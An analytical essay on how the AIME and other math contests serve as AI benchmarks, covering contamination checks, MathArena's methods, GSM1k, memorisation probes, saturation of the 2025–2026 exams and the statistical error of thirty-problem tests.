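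Four private tests are too few to show whether secrecy protects against saturation, since even a strong effect could go unnoticed. ARC-AGI gives better support for the view that secrecy is not enough, because there is at least a plausible account of how developers could get around the secrecy.

Expert curation is the most promising of the design choices, though the groups of tests being compared again differ in age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as one example of an expert-curated test that stayed unsaturated for years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, it lasted from 2019 until 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to solve it. Careful design may have delayed its saturation without preventing it.

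### What new problems can counter

Replacing the problems counteracts the two mechanisms that depend on specific problems. A model cannot have memorized a problem written after its training ended, and a variant that scored well by luck on last year's paper has no advantage on this year's. Both protections weaken once the new problems are public and developers start using them. The first is also incomplete, because training on old problems can improve a model's results on new ones of the same kind.

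Adding new problems of the same type and difficulty does not stop scores from rising as models become more capable or are trained on that type of task. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions regularly and still score high on the saturation index, although LiveBench had stagnated rather than saturated.

When scores are as close to the ceiling as they are on the AIME, new problems would lower them only slightly, even if contamination were heavy. Suppose a model scores 98 per cent and remembers the answers to half the problems, and that these are no harder than the rest. It must then have solved 96 per cent of the other half unaided, so it would score 96 per cent on an equally difficult new test. Its score could fall much further only if it had memorised nearly the whole test, or mainly the problems it could not solve.

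## What does a new set of problems each year protect against?

New problems protect against memorised answers if the developer finished the model before the problems became public. The model cannot have trained on them, and the developer cannot have used them to choose between versions of the model. Anyone can check this by comparing the two dates. That is useful because few developers let outsiders search their training data, and the usual filters miss many close copies of test problems anyway.

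The protection depends on whether the model came out before the exam. *Seirênes* (2026), a study of a method for training models to reason, used two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out before the 2025 AIME and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 came out after it, so the 2025 problems are a clean test only for the Qwen2.5 model. The 2026 problems are newer than both models and will remain a clean test for them. The 2024 problems are older than both models and may have been in their training data.

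Further training can undo the protection. *Seirênes* trained these finished models on public collections of competition problems, and some of those collections draw on old AMC and AIME exams. Any comparison of dates therefore has to account for all of a model's training data, including data added after its release.

Some researchers compare the exam date with a model's training cutoff instead of its release date. *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for language agents, describes the 2025 AIME, held on 6 and 12 February 2025, as a safer test for models with an earlier cutoff. This standard is looser than requiring release before the exam, which rules out both training on the problems and using them to decide which version to release. A cutoff before the exam rules out the training, but the developer may still have used the exam months later to choose a version.

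### How MathArena tests models on a new exam

Balunovic and colleagues designed MathArena to test models before they could have learned a new exam. They first choose reputable competitions that are hard enough to challenge leading models. For 2025 they used 162 problems from seven sources, including the AIME, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and two olympiads that require proofs.

When a competition publishes its problems, the team copies them into a standard format and checks each one by hand for typing and formatting errors. The organisers of every competition agreed to let the team republish their questions for non-commercial use, which avoids the kind of copyright trouble that arose over the MATH dataset.

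The team tests a model only if it is a contender for the highest score, the highest score among models that anyone can download, or the best accuracy at its price. It leaves out models that do not reason at length before answering because they consistently do worse.

Balunovic and colleagues then test each model once, collecting four answers to every problem. They use the developer's recommended settings without adjusting them. Trying several settings and reporting the best result would introduce the same kind of lucky selection that inflates scores on old tests.

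The grading program and a second AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then check the answers, and a person settles any disagreement. The team's review software also flags two kinds of response for a person to check. The first kind is very short, which may mean that the company running the model cut it off. If so, the team may run the model again through another company. The second kind has the correct answer in its reasoning, but the program failed to extract it.

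The public results table shows the average score and has a warning sign beside every model released after the competition. The sign means that the dates no longer rule out contamination, not that anyone has found evidence of it.

There is a small risk that even a model without a warning sign was trained on the problems. The team runs its tests between a few hours and a few days after a competition, and a company could in theory update its model in that time. Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely because training on new data takes much longer. A model could also have been trained on the problems if someone leaked them before the exam.

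### Had models seen the 2024 AIME?

If models had memorised parts of the 2024 AIME, they should do better on it than on the 2025 AIME. But the two exams may differ in difficulty, so Balunovic and colleagues used students' scores to adjust for this. For example, a model that scores as well as a top 10 per cent student on the 2025 exam should do the same on the 2024 exam if it hasn't memorised any of it.

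Many models beat their expected scores on the 2024 exam, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points above its expected score but solved only a third of the 2025 problems. The difference between the two years was much smaller on HMMT, which Balunovic and colleagues attribute to that competition's lower profile. Fewer websites discuss its problems, so fewer copies are likely to end up in training data.

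The result for QwQ-32B-Preview is the most convincing, because other models had much smaller gaps between the same two exams. The general gap of 10 to 20 points is harder to interpret. If the 2024 exam happened to have more problems that are easy for models but hard for students, every model would look contaminated. Testing fifty models does not solve this, because they all answered the same problems.

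Contamination also cannot explain most of reasoning models' performance on the AIME. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both came out before the 2025 exam and scored 81.7 and 86.7 per cent on it, respectively.

Another comparison of old and new exams shows how hard such gaps are to interpret. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with a training cutoff of July 2024. It scored 58.5 per cent on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7 per cent on the 2025 exam. The study attributes this drop, which looks like a sign of heavy memorisation, to unfinished answers. The model reached a final answer on 62 per cent of the old problems and 36.7 per cent of the new ones, and every answer it finished on the 2025 exam was correct. The study concludes that the new problems were probably harder or less familiar.

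This does not fully rule out memorisation, since a model that has memorised a solution may also finish sooner. The study found a small sign of memorisation. When the model failed to finish, it still correctly answered 6.6 per cent of the old problems, but none of the new ones.

### GSM1k, a newly written twin

A better comparison needs new problems that are as hard as the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) introduces such a set, GSM1k, for the word-problem test GSM8K.

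The team showed each writer three GSM8K problems that needed a certain number of steps and asked for a new problem that needed the same number. The writers were not allowed to use language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. This reduced 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a further quality check left 1,375. The team kept 1,205 of these to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K.

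To check that GSM1k resembled GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and asked them to find the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In a timed test, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 GSM8K problems, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

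Even so, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models, at almost every size, did worse on the new problems. The leading models of mid-2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

One possible reason is that leading developers were more careful to remove test problems from their training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the strongest models could solve the problems without remembering them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

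This fits the earlier calculation that contamination adds little to a score when a model could solve most of the problems without having trained on them. A strong model can therefore have been trained on much of a test and not score noticeably lower on new problems.

Memorisation also doesn't explain all of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems, according to their developers, but showed hardly any drop.

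Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on very similar problems or chose their final model by its GSM8K score. Choosing a model this way would probably not produce an 8-point drop on its own. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would inflate the score by only about 2 points.

### Asking a model to finish the question

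Comparing scores gives only indirect evidence of memorisation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for memorised text directly by giving models the first part of a problem and letting them continue writing. A model that has never seen the problem will rarely reproduce the rest word for word.

Wu and colleagues set out to explain why training with random rewards had raised Qwen2.5 models' scores on MATH-500 in other researchers' experiments but had done little for Meta's Llama models. They suspected that Qwen2.5 had already memorized many of the answers and that the training had only made it more likely to produce them.

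The table shows how often two models completed a problem exactly after seeing the first 60 per cent of its text.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out in 2024, so its training data cannot have included the last two tests. The results changed when the models were given the first 80 per cent of each problem instead of the first 60 per cent. Qwen then completed 16.7 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems and Llama completed 10 per cent, probably because contest problems often end with similar phrases. The results with 60 per cent of the text are therefore better evidence of memorisation.

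Qwen could often give the answer as well. It answered 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60 per cent of the text, compared with 72.2 per cent when given all of it. In one example, the prompt broke off before the condition that made the problem solvable. Qwen supplied the missing condition, worked through the problem and gave the right answer.

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen got four of the thirty problems right whether it was given all of the text or only 40 per cent. On the 2025 exam, it got five right with the full text and none with 60 per cent or less. Most of its correct answers on the 2024 exam therefore probably came from memory.

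But this would not have been clear from the model's scores on the full problems, because it solved one fewer problem on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 exam. It scored higher on the 2024 exam, as expected, only when Wu and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which gave 18.3 per cent for 2024 and 6.9 per cent for 2025.

Later studies support the finding that Qwen had memorised test problems, but support only part of the explanation for the effect of random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen2.5 model that had undergone this kind of training and copied its internal signals into the original model, one layer at a time. They traced the recall of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20. Adjusting particular neurons there made the model rely more or less on those answers. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern of memorisation, while Llama and OLMo,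 a model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can also help on newly generated problems. In one experiment, they randomly rewarded the answers of a partly trained OLMo model. Its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, though results varied widely. Memorised answers cannot explain that gain, so improvement under random rewards does not prove contamination. This result does not weaken the separate evidence from word-for-word completions.

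*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Researchers gave four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, some solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, and across all runs it reproduced 80.1 per cent of GSM8K with the answers. The other three models reproduced between 0.8 and 5.1 per cent.

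None of the four models reproduced any MATH-500 problems, but this does not prove the models had never seen them. The study counted a problem only if both the question and the reference answer matched the original, apart from capital letters and spacing. It would therefore have missed a problem if the model remembered the question but wrote its own solution.

The researchers also recalculated the scores, marking every reproduced problem as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The drop probably overstates the effect of contamination, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those problems anyway.

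### New problems can have old relatives

A model released before an exam cannot have been trained on its exact problems, but it may have been trained on very similar ones. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They list close matches for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

The first problem of the 2025 AIME I, for example, asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, 17 is *b* + 7 and 97 is 9*b* + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. A model that remembered the answer to that question would only have to pick out the bases above 9 and add them.

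Balunovic and colleagues say that the affected problems are mostly easy and do not change the overall results. The problems' positions support this, since six of the eight are among the first seven on their papers, where the AIME usually puts easier questions. A strong model would probably have solved them anyway. If it could solve 95 per cent of such problems unaided, knowing all eight answers would add only about 1.3 points to its score. A weaker model that could solve half of them might gain up to 13 points.

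Eight is probably a minimum. Another researcher, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, reported two of the relatives, which suggests that an automated search can miss some. Other relatives may be harder to recognise. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, parts of solutions and online discussions can all point to the answer. Developers cannot remove this material before a new exam, because they do not yet know its questions.

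Whether this counts as contamination is debatable, since students also prepare by solving old problems, and recognising a familiar idea is part of mathematical skill. But if a model has seen nearly the same question, a correct answer is weaker evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar one.

### How long does a February exam stay clean?

All twelve models in MathArena's main results table for 2025 came out after the February AIME. GPT-5 had the highest score on that exam, at 95 per cent. Among models available before the exam, o3-mini scored highest, at 86.7 per cent. The improvement between those scores may not be due to contamination, but the release dates cannot rule it out for any part of the gain.

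The same thing happened a year later. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes an expanded version of MathArena, lists GPT-5.5 as the leading model on the February 2026 AIME. GPT-5.5 came out in April, two months after the exam.

If an exam counts as clean only when it is held after a model's release, no model has a clean AIME on the day it comes out, because its developer could have used any existing exam. The next exam is only a few weeks away for a model released in January, but eleven months away for one released in March. If releases are spread evenly over the year, the average wait is six months. Many models will have been replaced by then, and MathArena stops testing a model once its developer releases a clearly better one.

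The training cutoff gives a longer period of protection. If models are released six months after their cutoff, one released in July has a January cutoff and cannot have trained on that February's exam, while one released in September has a March cutoff and might have. The table shows how the clean period depends on the time between cutoff and release.

| Time from cutoff to release | Latest release with a clean exam | Share of the year |
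|---|---|---|
| None | Early February | 0% |
| 3 months | Early May | 25% |
| 6 months | Early August | 50% |
| 9 months | Early November | 75% |
| 12 months or more | Until the next exam | 100% |

Results from Alibaba's Qwen3 models suggest that new problems can offer protection even when a model is released after the test. The models came out in April 2025, more than two months after that year's AIME. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base the first 60 per cent of each problem, it completed a third of the 2024 problems exactly but none of the 2025 ones. Its developers had probably collected most of its training data before the 2025 problems spread online. However, this test would not detect a model that remembered only the answers.

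The shares in the table are still upper limits. Developers often add newer data in later stages of training, so the cutoff date they publish for the main body of data may be too early. They can also use a new exam to choose between versions of a model right up to its release, which the training cutoff doesn't prevent.

Using several competitions shortens the wait for a clean test. Balunovic and colleagues listed numerical-answer contests in February, April and May of 2025 and planned to add three more in November. On that schedule, a model released in March could be tested on a new contest in April, and the longest wait would fall from a year to about six months.

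## Did yearly replacement keep the AIME informative?

About a year and a half after OpenAI adopted the AIME in September 2024, it stopped being informative for the best models, despite two new sets of problems in that time. Results on the first new set, in February 2025, showed that reasoning models had not simply memorised the 2024 exam. When the second set came out in February 2026, leading models could solve more than nine in ten of its problems without having seen them before.

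### From guessing to full marks

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks", including a bar exam score around the top 10 per cent. School mathematics contests were an exception. According to *GPT 4 Exam Results*, a copy of OpenAI's table of exam scores, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, between the 6th and 12th percentile. Random guessing also earns 30 on average, and leaving all 25 questions blank earns 37.5.

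A version of GPT-4 that could not see images scored 36, as did the older GPT-3.5. Yet GPT-4 earned 4 out of 5 on AP Calculus BC, a university-level exam that rewards standard methods more than inventive ones. It also scored 60 on the AMC 12, which is meant to be harder than the AMC 10. If it left nothing blank, it got ten answers right on the AMC 12 and five on the AMC 10. With only 25 questions on each paper, chance could explain much of the difference.

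The AIME was harder still. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gives inconsistent figures for GPT-4o on the 2024 exam. The main text reports 12 per cent, but the appendix reports 9.3 per cent for a single attempt and 13.4 per cent for the most common answer among 64. All three amount to about one to two problems out of fifteen. For o1, the figures are 74 per cent in the main text and 74.4 in the appendix. The o1-preview model, available to the public on the day of the announcement, scored 44.6 per cent.

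Scores on one exam had thus risen by 65 points in a single announcement. The exam was seven months old, so it was reasonable to suspect memorisation. The February 2025 exam could test this because o1 and o3-mini had been released before it, and both scored above 80 per cent. Balunovic and colleagues say their work that month was the first to show that reasoning models' results on old contests carried over to new ones. Checking for memorisation in this way was the most valuable use of a new AIME in AI evaluation.

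The table follows the single-attempt scores from there, and its last column shows which results are clean.

| Exam | Model | Score reported | Score | Out before the exam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | September 2024 | 9.3% | No |
| 2024 | o1 | September 2024 | 74.4% | No |
| 2025 | o3-mini | February 2025 | 86.7% | Yes |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | Autumn 2025 | 95.0% | No |
| 2026, AIME I only | Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 93.3% | Yes |
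| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 97% | No |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | September 2026 | 100% | No |

The February 2026 figure comes from *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects published results. Twelve days after the exam, the page listed six models with scores between 90.6 and 93.3 per cent. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, so they could not have trained on the problems.

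Models that could run code had nearly solved the exam even sooner. In a chart OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.5 per cent on the 2025 AIME with tools. The chart gives a score of 98.7 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run on a well-equipped laptop. Without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 89.2 per cent on MathArena. This lower score is a fairer comparison with students' results, because students work without calculators.

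### Why GPT-5.5 has two scores

In May, *Beyond Benchmarks* put GPT-5.5 at 97 per cent on the 2026 AIME. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a test of research-level proofs, lists its AIME score as 100 per cent as of 18 September 2026. Both figures come from MathArena, and neither publication explains the change.

With four answers to each of thirty problems, 97 per cent is about 116 correct out of 120, so the difference is about four answers. A second run or a correction to the grading could account for it. Over the same months, GPT-5.5 also rose from 97 to 98.5 per cent on HMMT and from 94 to 98.4 per cent on Apex Shortlist, a set of harder contest problems. Gains on three tests suggest that MathArena changed something in its testing or grading, though they could be due to chance.

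The Shortlist had 48 problems in May, which makes 192 answers at four per problem. No number of correct answers out of 192 gives the reported score of 98.40 per cent, but 185 out of 188 does, which would fit a set of 47 problems. MathArena may therefore have removed a problem and corrected others, but this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

Well before September, the AIME had stopped ranking the top models sensibly. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, reported on 3 June that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 100 per cent on MathArena's 2026 AIME, overtaking GPT-5.4, which had led with 99.17 per cent. The older GPT-5.4 was therefore slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on this exam. But across all of MathArena's final-answer contests, which include much harder problems, *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 92.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 82.3 per cent for GPT-5.4.

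### Evaluators retire the exam

Balunovic and colleagues anticipated this in 2025, when they wrote that leading models already solved nearly all but the hardest questions in final-answer contests, and that these contests might saturate "possibly as early as 2026". They expected to need harder competitions, but argued that MathArena could adapt because it was not tied to a fixed set of problems.

The prediction came true within a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the team still actively maintained only one of the seven competitions in the original MathArena, Project Euler. This website regularly adds mathematics problems that usually need a computer program to solve. In 2025, GPT-5 had solved only 55 per cent of its recent problems, even though it could run code.

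MathArena replaced the 2025 AIME and HMMT papers with the 2026 ones. The replacement worked as intended, but the tests were still saturated. Three months after the new exams, the team judged both "no longer useful for distinguishing among frontier models".

Vals AI archived its AIME test without adding the 2026 problems. By then, 27 models from nine developers had scored above 90 per cent. Qwen 3.5 Flash, one of the cheapest, scored 92.5 per cent, less than four points behind Claude Opus 4.7, which cost fifty times as much per input token. A buyer could tell from the scores that both models were good at contest mathematics, but not whether the more expensive one was worth its price.

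Six of the models in the Vals AI table also have scores on the 2026 AIME I, which give some evidence of whether the new problems spread out the leading models' scores again.

| Model | 2024 and 2025 papers, Vals AI | 2026 AIME I, Wizwand |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.7% | 90.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| GLM-5 | 91.7% | 92.7% |
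| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The average score fell by less than half a point, and the gap between the best and worst of the six models shrank from 12 points to under 3. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different evaluators and the second covers only fifteen problems. Still, it provides no evidence that new problems restored the test's ability to distinguish between these models.

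### New problems are not harder problems

New problems remove the advantage of memorised answers, but by 2026 the best models could score well without it. Distinguishing between these models requires harder problems, and nothing in the AIME's yearly cycle makes its problems harder.

Vals AI reports a historical median of 4 to 6 out of 15, which suggests that the MAA sets the difficulty of each AIME for much the same kind of student. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, the leading AI score rose from 1 or 2 problems out of 15 to 14 or 15.

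Results from four contests in early 2025 show how much difficulty matters when the problems are about equally new. Balunovic and colleagues ran the same twelve models on the AIME, HMMT and two other university-run contests for school students, BRUMO (Brown University) and CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon University).

| 2025 contest | Average of the 12 models | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
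| BRUMO | 91% | 80.8% | 95.8% | 15 points |
| AIME | 89% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 12 points |
| HMMT | 82% | 67.5% | 92.5% | 25 points |
| CMIMC | 76% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 32 points |

All four sets of problems were only months old, but the models' scores were spread about twice as widely on the two harder ones. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini tied at 87.5 per cent on the AIME, but on CMIMC GPT-5 mini scored 83.1 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.1, a difference of 25 points.

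The formula linking skill and difficulty to accuracy, which Recht and colleagues used for image classifiers, gives a rough estimate of how much harder the MAA would have to make the exam to challenge models again. Inverting its Φ puts GPT-5.5's 97 per cent at 1.88 on the underlying scale and a score of 50 per cent at zero, so the exam would have to become 1.88 units harder for GPT-5.5 to miss half the problems. That is nearly as large as the 1.98-unit jump from GPT-4o to o1 on the 2024 exam.

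If the harder exam affected students in the same way, a median student who now solves five problems would solve about one problem every six exams. A student at the threshold of the top 1 per cent would drop from between 12 and 13 problems to about 3. These figures are only illustrative, because problems that are hard for models may not be equally hard for people. But an exam on which most participants score zero cannot be used to select a team or encourage anyone to study mathematics, and the MAA has no reason to set one for AI evaluators.

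Switching to a harder school contest delays saturation, but not for long. The best of the twelve models scored 92.5 per cent on the 2025 HMMT, and by May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 97 per cent on the new edition. Models also score highly on unofficial versions of the AIME. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent on the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam by an olympiad training programme. The previous best score was 97.8 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.7. Memorising the official papers cannot explain these scores, because other people wrote the practice problems, although a model may have trained on the practice exam too.

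### How users undo the refresh

The MAA publishes new problems every year, but evaluators often keep using one year's exam long afterwards. Many papers on training methods, for example, report a score on "AMC 23", a set of 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12 exams, rewritten so that the answer is a number instead of one of five options. The MAA has held new AMC contests every November since then, but the set has stayed the same. By 2026, those problems and their solutions had been online for about three years, so the training data of a model trained that year could include them.

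Some evaluations keep using an old AIME after a newer one is available. *USA*, the September 2026 study of training methods for language agents, tests mathematics on the 2025 AIME, although the 2026 exams had been out for seven months. Its other mathematics test, the February 2026 HMMT, is more recent. The study's starting models, from the Qwen3 family, came out between the 2025 and 2026 AIMEs, so the 2026 problems could not have been in their training data.

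Researchers have a good reason to keep using an old exam, because they want to compare new training methods with published results on last year's problems. Switching to the new exam means running every earlier method again, which takes computing time and may be impossible if a model was never released. Keeping the old exam makes comparison simple but gives up the protection against contamination that made a yearly contest attractive.

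One compromise is to report scores on both years' exams. Researchers can then compare the old exam's score with earlier results and use the new exam to check whether the gain holds on problems the starting model could not have seen. This takes little extra work, because each year adds only thirty problems.

### What the AIME can still measure

*Beyond Benchmarks* suggests two remaining uses for the AIME and HMMT: testing smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods. Both are reasonable, since a test that is too easy for the strongest models can still be difficult for others.

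Small models still differ in their scores on the 2026 exam. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26 (Score)* lists seven models with scores from May 2026. Arcee's Trinity Mini scored 59.6 per cent, OLMo 3.1 32B Think 78.9 and Qwen3-Next 90.2. A model's size is usually measured in parameters, the values it learns in training. ZAYA1-8B has only 8 billion and uses 0.7 billion at a time, yet it scored 89.1 per cent, ahead of a Mistral model with 119 billion. The range is wide enough to be useful, but three of the seven models were already within about a point of each other near 90 per cent, so this use of the AIME may not last much longer than the first one did.

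Developers who trail the leading laboratories also still advertise their AIME scores. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares a large Korean model with other downloadable models and lists the 2026 AIME among the tests on which the Korean model leads. The lead cannot be large, because several downloadable models had already passed 92 per cent on the AIME I in February, less than 8 points below a perfect score.

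The AIME works better for measuring a large change to a single model. Vals AI tested several models both with and without extended reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 18.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 84.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.5% | 76.3% | 37.7 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27.1% | 91.9% | 64.8 points |

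These gains are far too large to come from one or two problems. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two Anthropic models, gained less, but it started at 76.9 per cent and could have gained at most about 23 points. Its smaller gain therefore does not show that it benefits less from reasoning.

Contamination can distort a comparison between two versions of one model, even when both were trained on the same old problems. Memorised answers cancel out only if they add the same number of points to each version, and a training method can change how often a model produces memorised answers. Suppose a model has memorised six of the thirty answers on an old AIME, but produces each of them only half the time. A method that makes it produce them every time adds an average of three correct answers, or 10 percentage points, without improving its reasoning.

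Wu and colleagues suspected something similar when random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores on old problems. Researchers often use Qwen models to study training methods and test them on the AIME and AMC, so the risk is greatest where those exams remain most popular.

Researchers can reduce it by testing on an exam newer than both the starting model and any data they add, and by repeating the experiment on a model from another family. The 2026 AIME is new enough if the starting model and the added data both date from before February 2026. If either is newer, the next suitable AIME is in early 2027, and a small model released now may score close to the maximum on it.

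## How much can a test of thirty problems show?

The AIME gives evaluators only thirty new problems each winter, far fewer than static tests such as GSM8K and MATH contain. Evaluators cannot easily get the rest from other contests, because Balunovic and colleagues found that only a limited number of contests each year are hard enough to challenge the best models.

### The error in a single score

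If a model solves 27 of 30 problems in one run, the textbook formula gives a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or 5.5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 11 points. Over many tests, 95 per cent of such intervals should contain the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of similar problems.

The interval in this example runs from 79 to 101 per cent, although accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that the formula relies on an approximation that works only for long tests. For a perfect score it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that thirty correct answers prove the model never makes mistakes. In their simulations, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5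 per cent of the time on tests of 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests.

One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, which never extends below 0 or above 100 per cent. It runs from 74 to 97 per cent for 27 correct answers out of 30, and from 89 to 100 per cent for a perfect score. A model that solves all thirty problems in one run might therefore still miss about one in nine similar problems.

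### Which answers, and which problems

Chance affects a score both through the answers a model happens to give and through the problems that happen to be on the paper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two:

variance of the score = (*D* + *A*/*K*) / *n*

Here *D* measures how much the model's chance of success differs from problem to problem, *A* measures how much its answers vary across repeated attempts at the same problem, and *K* is the number of answers per problem. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Repeated runs increase *K*, which reduces only the part that comes from *A*, while adding problems reduces both parts.

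Suppose a model always solves the same 27 of a test's thirty problems and always fails the other three. It will score 90 per cent on every run, but it might fail one problem or six on a different test. Running the first test a thousand times would not show how many it would fail on the other.

Balunovic and colleagues treat MathArena's four answers to each of the thirty problems as 120 independent trials when they calculate the error. A score of 90 per cent then has a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 5.5, and an interval of 5.4 points to each side. Miller calls this kind of pooling "inconsistent" because answers to the same problem are not independent. The calculation would be right if the model had a 90 per cent chance of solving each problem, because another attempt at an old problem would then be as informative as a new problem, but problems differ in difficulty.

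Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results within a group are. A model's four answers to a problem count as one observation if they are always all correct or all incorrect, and as four if they are no more alike than answers to different problems.

AIME answers fall somewhere in between. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared results from many models and tests and found a common pattern, in which a model nearly always solves some problems, nearly always fails others, and is unreliable on the rest. Under the formula that Wang fits to this pattern, *D* and *A* are equal. Applying it to a score of 90 per cent on thirty problems gives these errors:

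| What the evaluator wants to know | Answers per problem | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar problems | 1 | 5.5 points | ±10.7 |
| Accuracy on similar problems | 4 | 4.3 points | ±8.5 |
| Accuracy on similar problems | Unlimited | 3.9 points | ±7.6 |
| Accuracy on the same thirty problems | 4 | 1.9 points | ±3.8 |
| MathArena's formula | 4 | 2.7 points | ±5.4 |

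MathArena's interval is wide enough for predicting whether a model would get a similar score on the same test again, but too narrow for estimating how good the model is at problems of this kind. Under Wang's pattern, even unlimited runs would not justify using it for that estimate. Wang gives a driving theory test with published questions as an example where only the particular questions matter. The AIME is different, because replacing the test every year makes sense only if one set of problems can substitute for another.

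Balunovic and colleagues also checked their method by collecting 100 answers per problem from each of four models. They split each model's answers into 25 sets, with four answers per problem in each set, and scored each set. The scores for each model were close together, so four answers per problem are enough for a fairly stable result on a given test. But all 25 scores came from the same problems, so the experiment could not measure the effect of choosing different ones.

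Studies that do account for the choice of problems report much wider intervals. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) gives a model's score on the 2026 AIME as 8.4 per cent, plus or minus 8.1 points, even though the model answered each problem 32 times. Treating all 960 answers as independent would have given plus or minus 1.8 points. *STEPS* (2026), a study of a training method, reports a score of 69.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, with an interval from 54.6 to 82.1, and does not treat any single difference on the AIME as significant.

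Adding variants of the same problems doesn't help much either. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used grade-school problems built from templates that each produce many versions with different names and numbers. A small model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one selection of 100 problems to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Turning each AIME problem into ten variants would give an evaluator 300 problems, but probably not much more information about a model's general ability than the original thirty.

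### How seeds and settings change AIME scores

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how much scores change between runs. They tested nine small models 20 times each on the 2024 AIME and two other tests, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing.

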